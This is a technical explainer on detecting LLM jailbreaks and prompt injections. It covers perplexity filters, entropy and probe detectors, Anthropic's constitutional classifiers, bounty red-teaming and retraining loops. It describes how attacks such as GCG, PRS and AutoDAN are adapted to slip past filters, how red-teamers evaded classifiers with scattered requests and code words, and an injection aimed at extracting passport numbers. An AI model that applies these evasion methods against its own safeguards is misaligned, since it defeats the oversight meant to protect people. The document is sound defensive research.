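In a normal distribution, 5 per cent of values are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. A filter that flags 5 per cent of ordinary prompts therefore has its threshold at 4.8 + 1.645 × 1.0, or about 6.44. This threshold is 1.76 standard deviations below the mean for suffix attacks, so the filter catches 96 per cent of them. It is 3.89 standard deviations above the mean for fluent attacks, so the filter catches only about one in 20,000 of those.

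Other thresholds give these results:

| Threshold (log-perplexity) | Ordinary prompts flagged | Suffix attacks caught | Fluent attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.13 | 1% | 73% | almost none |
| 6.44 | 5% | 96% | 0.005% |
| 4.50 | 62% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 3.86 | 83% | over 99.9% | 90% |

To catch half of the fluent attacks, the filter would have to flag most ordinary prompts.

A more complex rule would not help much. Perplexity scores vary less among the fluent attacks than among ordinary prompts, so a filter could flag just the narrow band of scores where attacks are relatively most common. In this example, the best band with a 5 per cent false positive rate runs from about 4.33 to 4.47 and contains 11 per cent of the fluent attacks. No other rule based only on perplexity could catch more at that false positive rate. An attacker who knew the band could also avoid it by making the text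 slightly more or less predictable.

### How much the scores overlap in practice

Real prompts probably vary more in perplexity than the example assumes. In *AutoDAN: Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) computed the perplexity of more than 20,000 prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The median was 126, and they set the filter's threshold at 884, which 10 per cent of the prompts exceeded. If the log-perplexities were normally distributed, these figures would imply a standard deviation of about 1.5. Using 1.5 instead of 1 in the worked example raises the threshold for 5 per cent false positives to 7.27, and the filter then catches only about 65 per cent of the suffix attacks.

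Zhu and colleagues' attack, AutoDAN, is separate from the genetic algorithm of the same name. It searches for suffixes that are readable and also jailbreak the model. Its suffixes for Vicuna had an average perplexity of 12, far below the median for users' prompts. A perplexity filter would have had to flag more than 90 per cent of ordinary prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60 per cent.

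The comparison slightly favors the attack because the filter scored each suffix as a continuation of the request before it. Even the suffix's first word had context, unlike the first word of an ordinary prompt. A perplexity of 12 is also unusually low, so a filter that flagged very predictable text might catch these suffixes. But an attacker can easily make text less predictable, and NVIDIA's rule for flagging long, predictable prompts already has a high false positive rate.

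*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) also reports unusually predictable attacks, in the form of documents that an attacker plants among the texts a question-answering system consults. These are not jailbreaks, but a perplexity filter would have to separate them from genuine text in the same way. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the genuine documents had a mean perplexity of 29.0 (standard deviation 101.1), while the planted ones had a mean of 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1).

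The paper measures the overlap with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 when a score separates two groups perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. The AUC was 0.548 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.760 on another set. It would be 0.99 for the suffix attacks in the worked example. On financial texts, the planted documents were more predictable than the genuine ones, so a filter that rejects high-perplexity text missed all of them. Rejecting low-perplexity text instead would have penalised the most reliable genuine passages.

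*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) reports the most one-sided result on jailbreaks. The audit tested 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, on six open models. Its perplexity detector failed to flag 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, and 346 of those records were successful jailbreaks.

The 3,000 records amount to a test of only 100 prompts. The detector reads only the prompt, so its result doesn't depend on which of the six models is used, and a prompt that passes the strictest threshold also passes the other four. None of the 100 prompts was detected, so the detection rate for prompts like these is probably below 3 per cent. According to the audit, a "token-ratio heuristic" also filtered 803 other records, which is hard to reconcile with a detector that flagged none of these prompts.

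The attacks passed the filter at the thresholds Pratap and colleagues tried. They conclude that no threshold could catch these attacks without discarding most harmless traffic, but they did not score any harmless prompts, so their data do not support that conclusion. They did not tune the prompts to evade the filter. The prompts probably passed because they were ordinary prose, as in the 2023 tests of hand-written jailbreaks.

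### Google DeepMind's test on prompt injections

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter against indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a meeting invitation without knowing that it contains instructions to send private data to the attacker. The researchers used this kind of attack to try to extract passport numbers from a version of Gemini 2.0 without its usual safeguards.

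They set the filter's threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless texts, which they already considered a high rate. The success rate is the share of test conversations in which the attack worked and the filter did not flag it:

| Attack | No filter | With filter | With filter, attack optimised against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Beam search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor-critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |

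TAP and the actor-critic attack write their instructions in natural language, so Shi and colleagues did not expect the filter to stop them. The beam search adds a string of random tokens, which the filter should have detected. In a separate test on Gemini 1.5, the filter did detect 68 to 90 per cent of the beam search's texts, with a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent.

The two results are compatible because the table gives the success rate of each attack's best text. If a filter catches three quarters of an attacker's texts and its misses are independent, an attacker who makes ten texts has about a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

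Optimising TAP and the beam search against the filter made them less successful. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback without making the model much safer. Texts optimised without the filter still worked almost every time, which supports this.

These figures show that a filter that rejects one harmless text in a hundred can still let through natural-language attacks on a large commercial model. They concern injected instructions, so they do not measure how often a jailbreak would have succeeded against Gemini.

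### Fluent on average, strange in places

Some tests suggest that a perplexity filter can stop the genetic algorithm AutoDAN. *LatentBreak* (2025) uses a filter that measures perplexity over ten-token windows. At a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, the filter reduced the success of both GCG and AutoDAN to almost zero on the open models tested.

*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reaches the opposite result by scoring whole prompts. It pools the prompts from several attacks and removes those with the highest perplexity. Raising the share removed from 10 to 20 per cent cut the number of GCG prompts left from 424 to 213, but removed only two of 1,040 AutoDAN prompts. At both levels, about 40 per cent of the remaining AutoDAN prompts were successful jailbreaks.

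Averaging probably explains much of the disagreement. AutoDAN's word-level search sometimes inserts a word that fits its sentence badly. That word can push a ten-token window over the threshold, but it hardly changes the average for a prompt of several hundred tokens.

A windowed filter is therefore harder to pass for attacks that are fluent only on average. It does not stop attacks in which every sentence is natural, and *LatentBreak* reports that its attack kept a substantial success rate under the same filter. AutoDAN's prompts failed in that test, but its search had not adapted them to the filter.

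### What a perplexity limit costs the attacker

Keeping every part of a prompt reasonably predictable might make an attack less effective. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss of effectiveness. Its threat model, which defines what an attacker is allowed to do, permits any single prompt that passes a particular perplexity filter and assumes the attacker knows how the filter works.

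The filter uses a bigram model, which estimates the probability of each token from only the one before it:

P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v)

Here C(v, w) is the number of times token w follows token v in a large collection of text, and C(v) is the number of times v occurs. If "kettle" occurs 1,000 times and "boiled" follows it 50 times, the probability of "boiled" after "kettle" is 0.05. Boreiko and colleagues built their model from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. They added one to every count so that a pair missing from the collection would have a small probability instead of zero.

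The filter slides an eight-token window along the prompt and computes the perplexity of the seven pairs of adjacent tokens inside it. It blocks the prompt if any window reaches 38,276, a threshold that 99.9 per cent of windows from natural text stay below. This threshold is very loose. If an ordinary pair has a probability of 0.01 and an unseen pair one in ten million, a window with three unseen pairs has a perplexity of about 14,000 and passes, while one with four has a perplexity of about 72,000 and fails.

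A model that scores prompts by their token pairs is useful for comparing attacks because a prompt gets the same score whichever model it targets. Researchers can also see exactly which pairs raised the score. Boreiko and colleagues found that using longer token sequences made the filter worse, because many natural sequences did not occur in the text collection.

They tested five attacks on ten open models with up to 13 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests. They first applied the filter to the original attacks, then adapted each attack so that its search discarded candidates the filter would block. The table gives the average share of requests on which each attack succeeded:

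| Attack | How it makes prompts | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Optimises a suffix using gradients | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| PRS | Adds a fixed template and randomly changes a suffix | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a human-written jailbreak | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| BEAST | Builds a suffix from likely next tokens | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| PAIR | Has a language model rewrite the request | 13% | 13% | 13% |

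(The paper prints 9 per cent for the original GCG attack with the filter, but that is the sum of the ten models' rates. Their mean is about 1 per cent.)

The filter stopped nearly all the original GCG and PRS prompts, but both attacks regained most of their success once adapted to it. The filter barely reduced the success of PAIR and BEAST, because their prompts were already predictable enough to pass. However, both were much weaker than PRS even without the filter. On these models, an attacker would have done better to adapt a strong attack to the filter than to choose one designed for fluency.

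The limit's effect on attack success depended heavily on the target model. On the smaller Llama 2 model, it reduced PRS's success rate from 82 to 63 per cent and GCG's from 36 to 24 per cent. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, PRS's rate fell only from 97 to 96 per cent. Even without the limit, PRS suffixes for Llama 3.1 used token pairs that were more common than those in the suffixes for Llama 2. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1's developers may have trained it to resist gibberish, which would favour more natural attacks.

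Small differences in the table mean little, because the judge had a false positive rate of 4 per cent against human labels. Success rates of a few per cent could therefore be judging errors. All ten models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the results do not predict how often these attacks would work on a leading model in 2026.

### Passing the filter without being fluent

The adapted PRS prompts passed the filter but were still not good English. On Llama 2, the median bigram perplexity of their windows fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the limit. The same windows still had a median perplexity of 56,338 under Llama 2 itself, so a filter based on a full language model could have caught many of them.

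Boreiko and colleagues therefore ran another test on Llama 2 with 50 requests, adapting PRS to a windowed filter that used the model's own probabilities. They again set the threshold to let through 99.9 per cent of ordinary prompts:

| Filter on Llama 2 | Success of adapted PRS | Median computation, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 |
| Bigram model | 62% | 1.5 |
| Llama 2's own windowed perplexity | 62% | 6.8 |

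This result undermines the most encouraging finding from 2023, when Jain and colleagues could not make GCG's suffixes both predictable and effective. They failed partly because of the limits of the search. The newer attack, which used a hand-written template as well as an optimised suffix, succeeded against a model with more safety training than Vicuna.

Filtering with the full language model instead of the bigram model made the attack require more computation, but did not make it less successful. Boreiko and colleagues warn that such a defence can seem stronger than it is, because researchers with limited computing power may give up before they find the attacks that work.

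With a threshold this loose, optimised suffixes only have to be as predictable as the oddest ordinary prompts that the filter lets through. The test therefore does not show that they can be as predictable as a typical prompt, but they do not need to be to pass the filter. If many kinds of people use the system, the operator has to accept a wide range of text, and an attack only has to fall within that range.

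### Why operators cannot simply lower the threshold

A lower threshold does make attacks less successful. When Boreiko and colleagues set the bigram filter to let through only 95 per cent of natural text, PRS struggled to exceed a success rate of 25 per cent on Llama 2. But they calibrated the 95 per cent figure on single windows, so the filter would probably block more than 5 per cent of whole natural prompts, especially long ones.

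Some users would also suffer much more than others. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests into other languages and ran them through the bigram filter at its original, loose threshold:

| Language | Requests blocked |
|---|---|
| English | 0.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% |
| French | 37.7% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 0% |

The requests were harmful, but their content was the same in every language, so the differences in rates come from the language. Finnish and Hungarian build long words from many parts, which produces token pairs that are rare in a mostly English collection. The low rates for Russian and Chinese may come from the tokenizer, which splits text in other scripts into very small pieces that often follow one another. A single false positive rate, measured mostly on English, would not show these differences.

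Attackers can also exploit the variety of legitimate text. On most of the models Boreiko and colleagues examined, the adapted GCG and PRS prompts relied on token pairs from computer code, and on Llama 2, GCG used an unusually large share of pairs from Reddit. These pairs are rare in most text, but a filter has to allow them because programmers paste code into chatbots and people write informally.

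A perplexity filter works better against suffix attacks when an operator's users all write similar prompts. If the standard deviation for ordinary prompts in the worked example were 0.5 instead of 1, a filter with 5 per cent false positives would catch 99.9 per cent of the suffix attacks, but still only about 1 per cent of the fluent ones.

### What a perplexity filter is still good for

A perplexity filter remains useful against prompts that haven't been adapted to evade it. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, a bigram filter, which uses a table of word-pair counts, blocked almost every original GCG and PRS prompt and about one ordinary prompt in a thousand. An attacker who copies a published suffix or runs a standard optimiser unchanged may therefore be blocked. A bigram filter also needs little computation because it only looks up counts. Shi and colleagues note that a filter using the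 model's own probabilities might need little extra computation, since the model calculates them anyway.

The filter can also catch attacks that contain nothing harmful for a safety classifier to recognise. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) studies prompts that waste the provider's computing power by making a model generate far too much text. The paper calibrates a perplexity filter on 735 real user prompts, to false positive rates of 1 and 5 per cent. The filter flagged every successful prompt found by random search, while Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged few. Prompts that a language model helped produce were much closer to natural language, and Llama Guard again flagged few.

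Safety classifiers and perplexity filters often miss different jailbreaks. A classifier may detect the harmful request in a fluent prompt that passes a perplexity filter, while the filter may flag an optimised suffix that confuses the classifier. An operator can run both, but the perplexity filter adds little protection against an attacker who writes in ordinary sentences.

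## Detectors that look for drift, intent or harmful output

A detector can use signals other than the average predictability of a prompt. Suppose a school's chatbot must not reveal the answers to next week's history test. A safeguard could look for strange text in the prompt, such as an optimised suffix, for a request for the answers, however a pupil words it, or for the answers themselves in the reply, whatever the prompt was. If a pupil asks in good English for a short play in which a teacher reads the answers aloud, the text isn't strange, and a classifier that judges requests might accept it as creative writing. But the play is useful to the pupil only if it contains the answers, and a check on the reply can find them.

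### Judging tokens together with their neighbours

In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) label each token as ordinary or adversarial instead of averaging over a whole prompt or a fixed window. They assume that an ordinary token has the probability a language model gives it. For an adversarial token they assume, more crudely, that the attacker drew it at random from all N printable tokens, which gives it a probability of 1/N.

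Picking the likelier label for each token separately would flag many rare surnames. The method therefore charges a penalty λ every time the label changes, and looks for the labels with the lowest total cost:

total cost = Σ cost of each token's label + λ × number of changes

An ordinary label costs the token's loss, and an adversarial label costs ln N. (A further term, left out here, makes the detector more or less suspicious overall.)

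Suppose N is 50,000, so ln N is about 10.8, and λ is 5. Giving an adversarial label to a surname with a loss of 14 in the middle of a normal sentence would reduce the total penalty by 3.2, but changing to that label and back would add 10, so the surname keeps its normal label. If the last ten tokens of a prompt have an average loss of 13, relabelling them reduces the penalty by about 22 and the single change of label adds only 5, so the detector flags all ten. The flagged stretch can have any length, which avoids the problem of a suffix that straddles two windows.

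In the main test, the detector used the smallest version of GPT-2 and correctly classified all 107 GCG prompts and all 107 plain requests. It found about 98 per cent of the suffix tokens, and about 89 per cent of the tokens it flagged belonged to a suffix. With no misses in 107 prompts, the true miss rate for prompts like these is probably below 3 per cent. The false positive rate is harder to judge, because the plain requests contained little of the code, slang and foreign text that can cause false positives in perplexity filters.

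Fluent text defeats this detector for the same reason it defeats a threshold. In the example, a token with a loss of 3 would have a penalty 7.8 higher if labeled adversarial, and a longer run of such tokens increases the difference. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes adversarial tokens have high perplexity and appear in unbroken runs, and that it may need revision if attackers change how they generate prompts.

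*Broken-Token* (2025) describes a detector for enciphered text. Tokenizers give common strings their own tokens, so enciphered text splits into more and shorter tokens than the same text in plain language. The detector measures characters per token, which takes very little computation. A jailbreak in ordinary English would have a normal ratio, so the detector would not flag it.

### Adding up small changes in entropy

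A fluent suffix may still differ from the request before it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, measure this with next-token entropy, the model's uncertainty about a token before that token appears:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. If four tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. Unlike loss, entropy does not depend on which token comes next. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that high entropy helps an attacker, because an optimiser then has many plausible tokens to choose from and can keep the text fluent.

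The detector takes its standard of normal entropy from the system prompt, which stays the same from one conversation to the next. It finds the median entropy there and the usual distance from that median. It then converts each entropy value in the user's message to a score z, which is 0 at the median and 1 at roughly one standard deviation above it. Finally, it updates a running sum S at every token, starting from 0:

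S = max(0, S + z − k)

The constant k is a small allowance that stops minor fluctuations from building up, and the sum never falls below 0. The detector raises an alarm when the sum gets high enough. E. S. Page published this procedure, known as CUSUM, in 1954.

With k = 0.3 and an alarm level of 4, a single spike and a small but steady rise have very different effects:

| Token | Spike: z | Spike: S | Steady rise: z | Steady rise: S |
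|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 9 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 |

The spike has died away by the fourth token. The steady rise brings the sum to the alarm level of 4 at the eighth token and above it at the ninth. The alarm comes at the ninth token if the sum must exceed the level, or at the eighth if it only has to reach it, which is the rule Alshaalan and Rodrigues use. The last token at which the sum was 0 gives an estimate of where the suffix begins.

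The main experiments used k = 0 and a much higher alarm level. The researchers' conference poster shows a level of 43.9 for the smaller Llama 2 model. The sum rose abruptly on GCG suffixes and gradually on fluent ones. With a steady z of 0.8, the sum would take 55 tokens to reach 43.9, so a short fluent suffix could end before the alarm was raised.

### A benchmark matched for perplexity

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attacks, including GCG and both methods called AutoDAN. They also chose 1,012 harmless prompts, many not in English, to match the perplexities of three fluent attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity then performed about as well as chance (an AUC of 0.5), with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six open models tested.

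They compared the entropy detector with windowed perplexity, using the best window size for each model. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R with equal weight, as 2PR / (P + R). Half the prompts were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67.

| Model | Windowed perplexity: F1 | Entropy detector: F1 | Windowed perplexity: AUC | Entropy detector: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
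| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The entropy detector was clearly better on both Llama models and the larger Qwen model, and about equal on the others. But the running sum contributed more than the entropy. When the researchers applied the sum to each token's loss instead of its entropy, the F1 score on the smaller Llama 2 rose from 0.82 to 0.87. Token probabilities can therefore help detect fluent suffixes even when the averages match, provided the detector accounts for their order. The researchers kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

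The false positive rate is too high for a filter that rejects everything it flags. In a smaller test with the same kind of matching, the detector caught 84 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 29 per cent of harmless prompts. Those harmless prompts were difficult by design, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms.

The detector may be more useful for deciding which prompts need a check that takes more computation. Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran it ahead of two versions of the Llama Guard classifier on 17,297 prompts, of which 4 per cent were attacks. This cut calls to the first version by 42 per cent and to the second by 34 per cent, with almost no change in F1. They chose the detector's thresholds afterwards to save the most calls without lowering the rounded F1. At the thresholds with the highest F1, the savings were 22 and 17 per cent.

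The detector's advantage over windowed perplexity also disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers left out each of the five attacks in turn when setting the threshold, then tested the detector on the one left out. Its average F1 score was 0.47, compared with 0.48 for windowed perplexity. Both scores are low partly because each test set had at most 312 attack prompts but all 1,012 harmless prompts, which reduces precision.

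All the attacks in the benchmark were suffixes, including those from the genetic algorithm AutoDAN, although the original method evolves a whole role-play prompt. A jailbreak template written in one style throughout may have no point where the entropy shifts.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Unlike these detectors, a safety classifier assesses what a prompt asks for, and it can learn to recognise a request in many different wordings if its training data contain them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic produces such data from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules name the kinds of content a model may and may not produce. In an example about chemical weapons, they allow a model to explain high-school chemistry but not to help someone acquire restricted chemicals. Listing allowed content helps keep the classifier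 from treating all chemistry as dangerous.

The training data are mostly synthetic. A language model not trained to refuse writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them as known types of jailbreak. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and adding harmless conversations helps limit false positives. If a new danger appears, developers can change the rules and generate new examples without first collecting real attacks.

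The team used these data to train an input classifier, which checks the prompt, and an output classifier, which processes the reply without the prompt. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as this estimate exceeds a threshold, so users can read a harmless reply while the model is writing it. Because the system cannot undo a stop, the later part of training uses mainly the highest estimate so far instead of the latest one. For example, if successive estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the highest so far are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. Training on these values penalises a false alarm even if the next few tokens would have corrected it.

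### The 2025 red-teaming and the cost of the classifiers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

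None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions to that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

The most successful attacks mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it looked like harmless science, while others obtained very long replies that earned points by covering a lot of material. Fluent rewording could get past the classifiers, but Sharma and colleagues believe many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

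The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. A system that refuses this much is far easier to defend than one people would want to use, so the red-teaming does not show that a practical version would be as robust.

The team then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons only. It raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. The refusal figure is fairly imprecise because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74 per cent.

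In automated tests, the practical version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. Some of these attempts used techniques that were not in the training data. But bounty participants never attacked this version, so no system in the study had both the low refusal rate and the thousands of hours of human testing.

### Probes and classifiers that read the whole exchange

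In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to fix weaknesses that later testing had found in the pair of classifiers. Attackers evaded the input classifier by scattering parts of a request through a harmless document and having the model reassemble them. They evaded the output classifier by having the model use innocent-sounding code words, which the classifier could not interpret without seeing the prompt.

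These tricks reduced the model's abilities. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other. The relative losses, called jailbreak taxes, are 56 and 34 per cent. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers could find versions that do less damage.

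Their main fix was an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt as the model writes. It can connect a code word in the reply to the instruction that introduced it. But the first version needed 50 per cent more compute than the older pair of classifiers.

To save computation, the researchers added a lightweight first stage that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally intensive classifier. A false alarm at this stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first stage can be much more sensitive than a standalone filter.

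In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the protected model's own activations. These are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and converts the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and w · a is the sum of the products. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95.

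The probe needs little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion. However, the developer has to train a probe on the activations of the model it will protect, and someone who can only send prompts to a model cannot add one.

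One unusual token can produce a high score, so the system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens. In training, each label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. The probe can then give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange without a penalty, but it is still penalized heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

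On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe performed almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that the probe relies on different evidence.

The final system therefore sends an exchange to the Haiku classifier if the probe's score is high enough, and bases its decision on a weighted average of both scores. In December 2025, Anthropic ran it on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without affecting users. Of all exchanges, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent to the classifier and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent.

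### What the successor's results show

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that answers at least six of eight weapons-related questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Traffic refused | Computation (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
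| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The computation figures, including the final system's 3.5 per cent, are relative to the older pair of classifiers, not to the model they protect. The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. The 23.7 per cent from 2025 was relative to the model itself. If the older pair still added that much computation, the final system would add less than 1 per cent, but this is only a rough guess because the classifiers and models have changed.

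Most of the drop in refusal rate that the paper reports, from 0.38 per cent in 2025 to 0.05 per cent, comes from something other than the probe and the exchange classifier, possibly different rules, thresholds or traffic. The paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic. The final system also refused slightly more than either of the two intermediate ones.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. The vulnerability rate was the lowest of the four, but the counts are small. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time. An attack that answered seven of the eight questions would count as a universal jailbreak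 under FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters, but Cunningham and colleagues require all eight.

Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The failure to find one in the final system's bounty programme is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

### Why the reply helps, and what classifiers can still miss

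An automated search can reword a prompt in many ways as long as the model still complies, but it has less freedom with the reply, which must contain the information the attacker wants. An output classifier may therefore detect an attack even when a fluent prompt hides its purpose from an input classifier.

Sharma and colleagues measured the benefit of the classifiers on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming. With refusal training alone, about 14 per cent of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier gave most of the improvement, reducing this to 2 per cent. Adding the output classifier as well stopped three quarters of the remaining attacks, leaving 0.5 per cent. Even on a model without refusal training, only about 16 per cent of the prompts succeeded, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to avoid the classifiers.

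At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, an attacker would need about 600 independent attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. But a dangerous project may require many detailed answers, which is why both Anthropic studies focus on universal jailbreaks.

Exchange classifiers make coded replies harder to hide, but they can't detect harm that no single exchange reveals, such as when an attacker splits a project into ordinary technical questions. Stricter rules would catch more of these questions but would also block students and researchers who ask them for legitimate reasons.

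The classifiers also cover only the subjects in their rules. Both studies deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their results are little evidence about fluent jailbreaks for fraud or malware. A developer can write rules for other subjects, but the boundary between harmful and legitimate requests may be less clear there, and each additional classifier can lead to more refusals.

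Even an accurate classifier fails if the surrounding software doesn't act on its output. One report in the 2025 programme seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the team then found a bug that had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply.

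## Continuous red-teaming and classifier retraining

Developers train a classifier on the attacks they know about at the time. Search programs and people keep finding new ones, so developers have to retrain the classifier on those and then look for attacks that get past the new version. They can retrain the protected model in the same cycle, so that it resists more attacks without a filter.

### One round of the loop

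A round has eight steps:

1. Collect attacks from search programs, bounty reports and users' traffic.
2. Label each prompt as harmful or harmless.
3. Remove near-duplicates.
4. Generate relatives of each remaining attack.
5. Add harmless prompts that resemble the attacks.
6. Retrain the classifier or the model.
7. Test it on harmless traffic and on kinds of attack left out of the training data.
8. Deploy the new version and monitor it for attacks that can start the next round.

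Suppose a pupil gets a school's chatbot to reveal the answers to next week's history test by asking for a play in which a teacher reads them aloud. The school finds the conversation in its logs and labels the prompt as an attack. A language model then writes variants of the prompt, such as requests for a radio script or a bedtime story containing the answers. The school adds harmless requests for plays about history lessons, retrains its classifier on all of these prompts, and tests it on a form left out of the training data, such as a song. If the classifier blocks the plays but not the song, it has overfitted to the known family of attacks and has not learned to recognise requests for the answers in general.

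Search programs can supply the most attacks but may explore too narrowly. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* (2026) describes two common designs. In one, an attacker model invents strategies by trial and error and tends to settle on a narrow range of successful ones. In the other, a program combines published requests and tactics at random, which gives variety but makes no use of what has already worked. Researchers at Capital One kept the published requests and tactics and added a bandit algorithm, which learns which combinations to try next. Over 10,000 trials, this more than doubled the success rate of random combination on three open models. Each run took 70 to 120 hours of GPU time.

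The Capital One system has a setting that makes it explore more widely or concentrate on what works. But its successful attacks against one model fell into nine families of tactics, and their categories matched those in the public collection it drew on. It was better at finding effective combinations of known attacks than at finding new kinds. To find new kinds, a developer also needs bounty reports and traffic.

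User traffic is the source of training data most likely to be mislabelled. Almost all of it is harmless, so an automatic judge can collect far more false alarms than attacks, just as a perplexity filter can. Retraining on the false alarms would teach the classifier to block ordinary users. Errors in labelling a search program's output do less damage to an input classifier, because a failed request for something harmful is still an attack, even if the judge recorded it as a success.

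Near-duplicates distort testing as well as training. Suppose a fuzzer's 20 templates produce 500 prompts each, and a developer sets aside a random fifth of the 10,000 prompts as a test set. Every template will almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets, so a classifier that has only memorised the templates will get a nearly perfect score. Holding out whole templates makes the test harder, and holding out a whole family of attacks makes it harder still.

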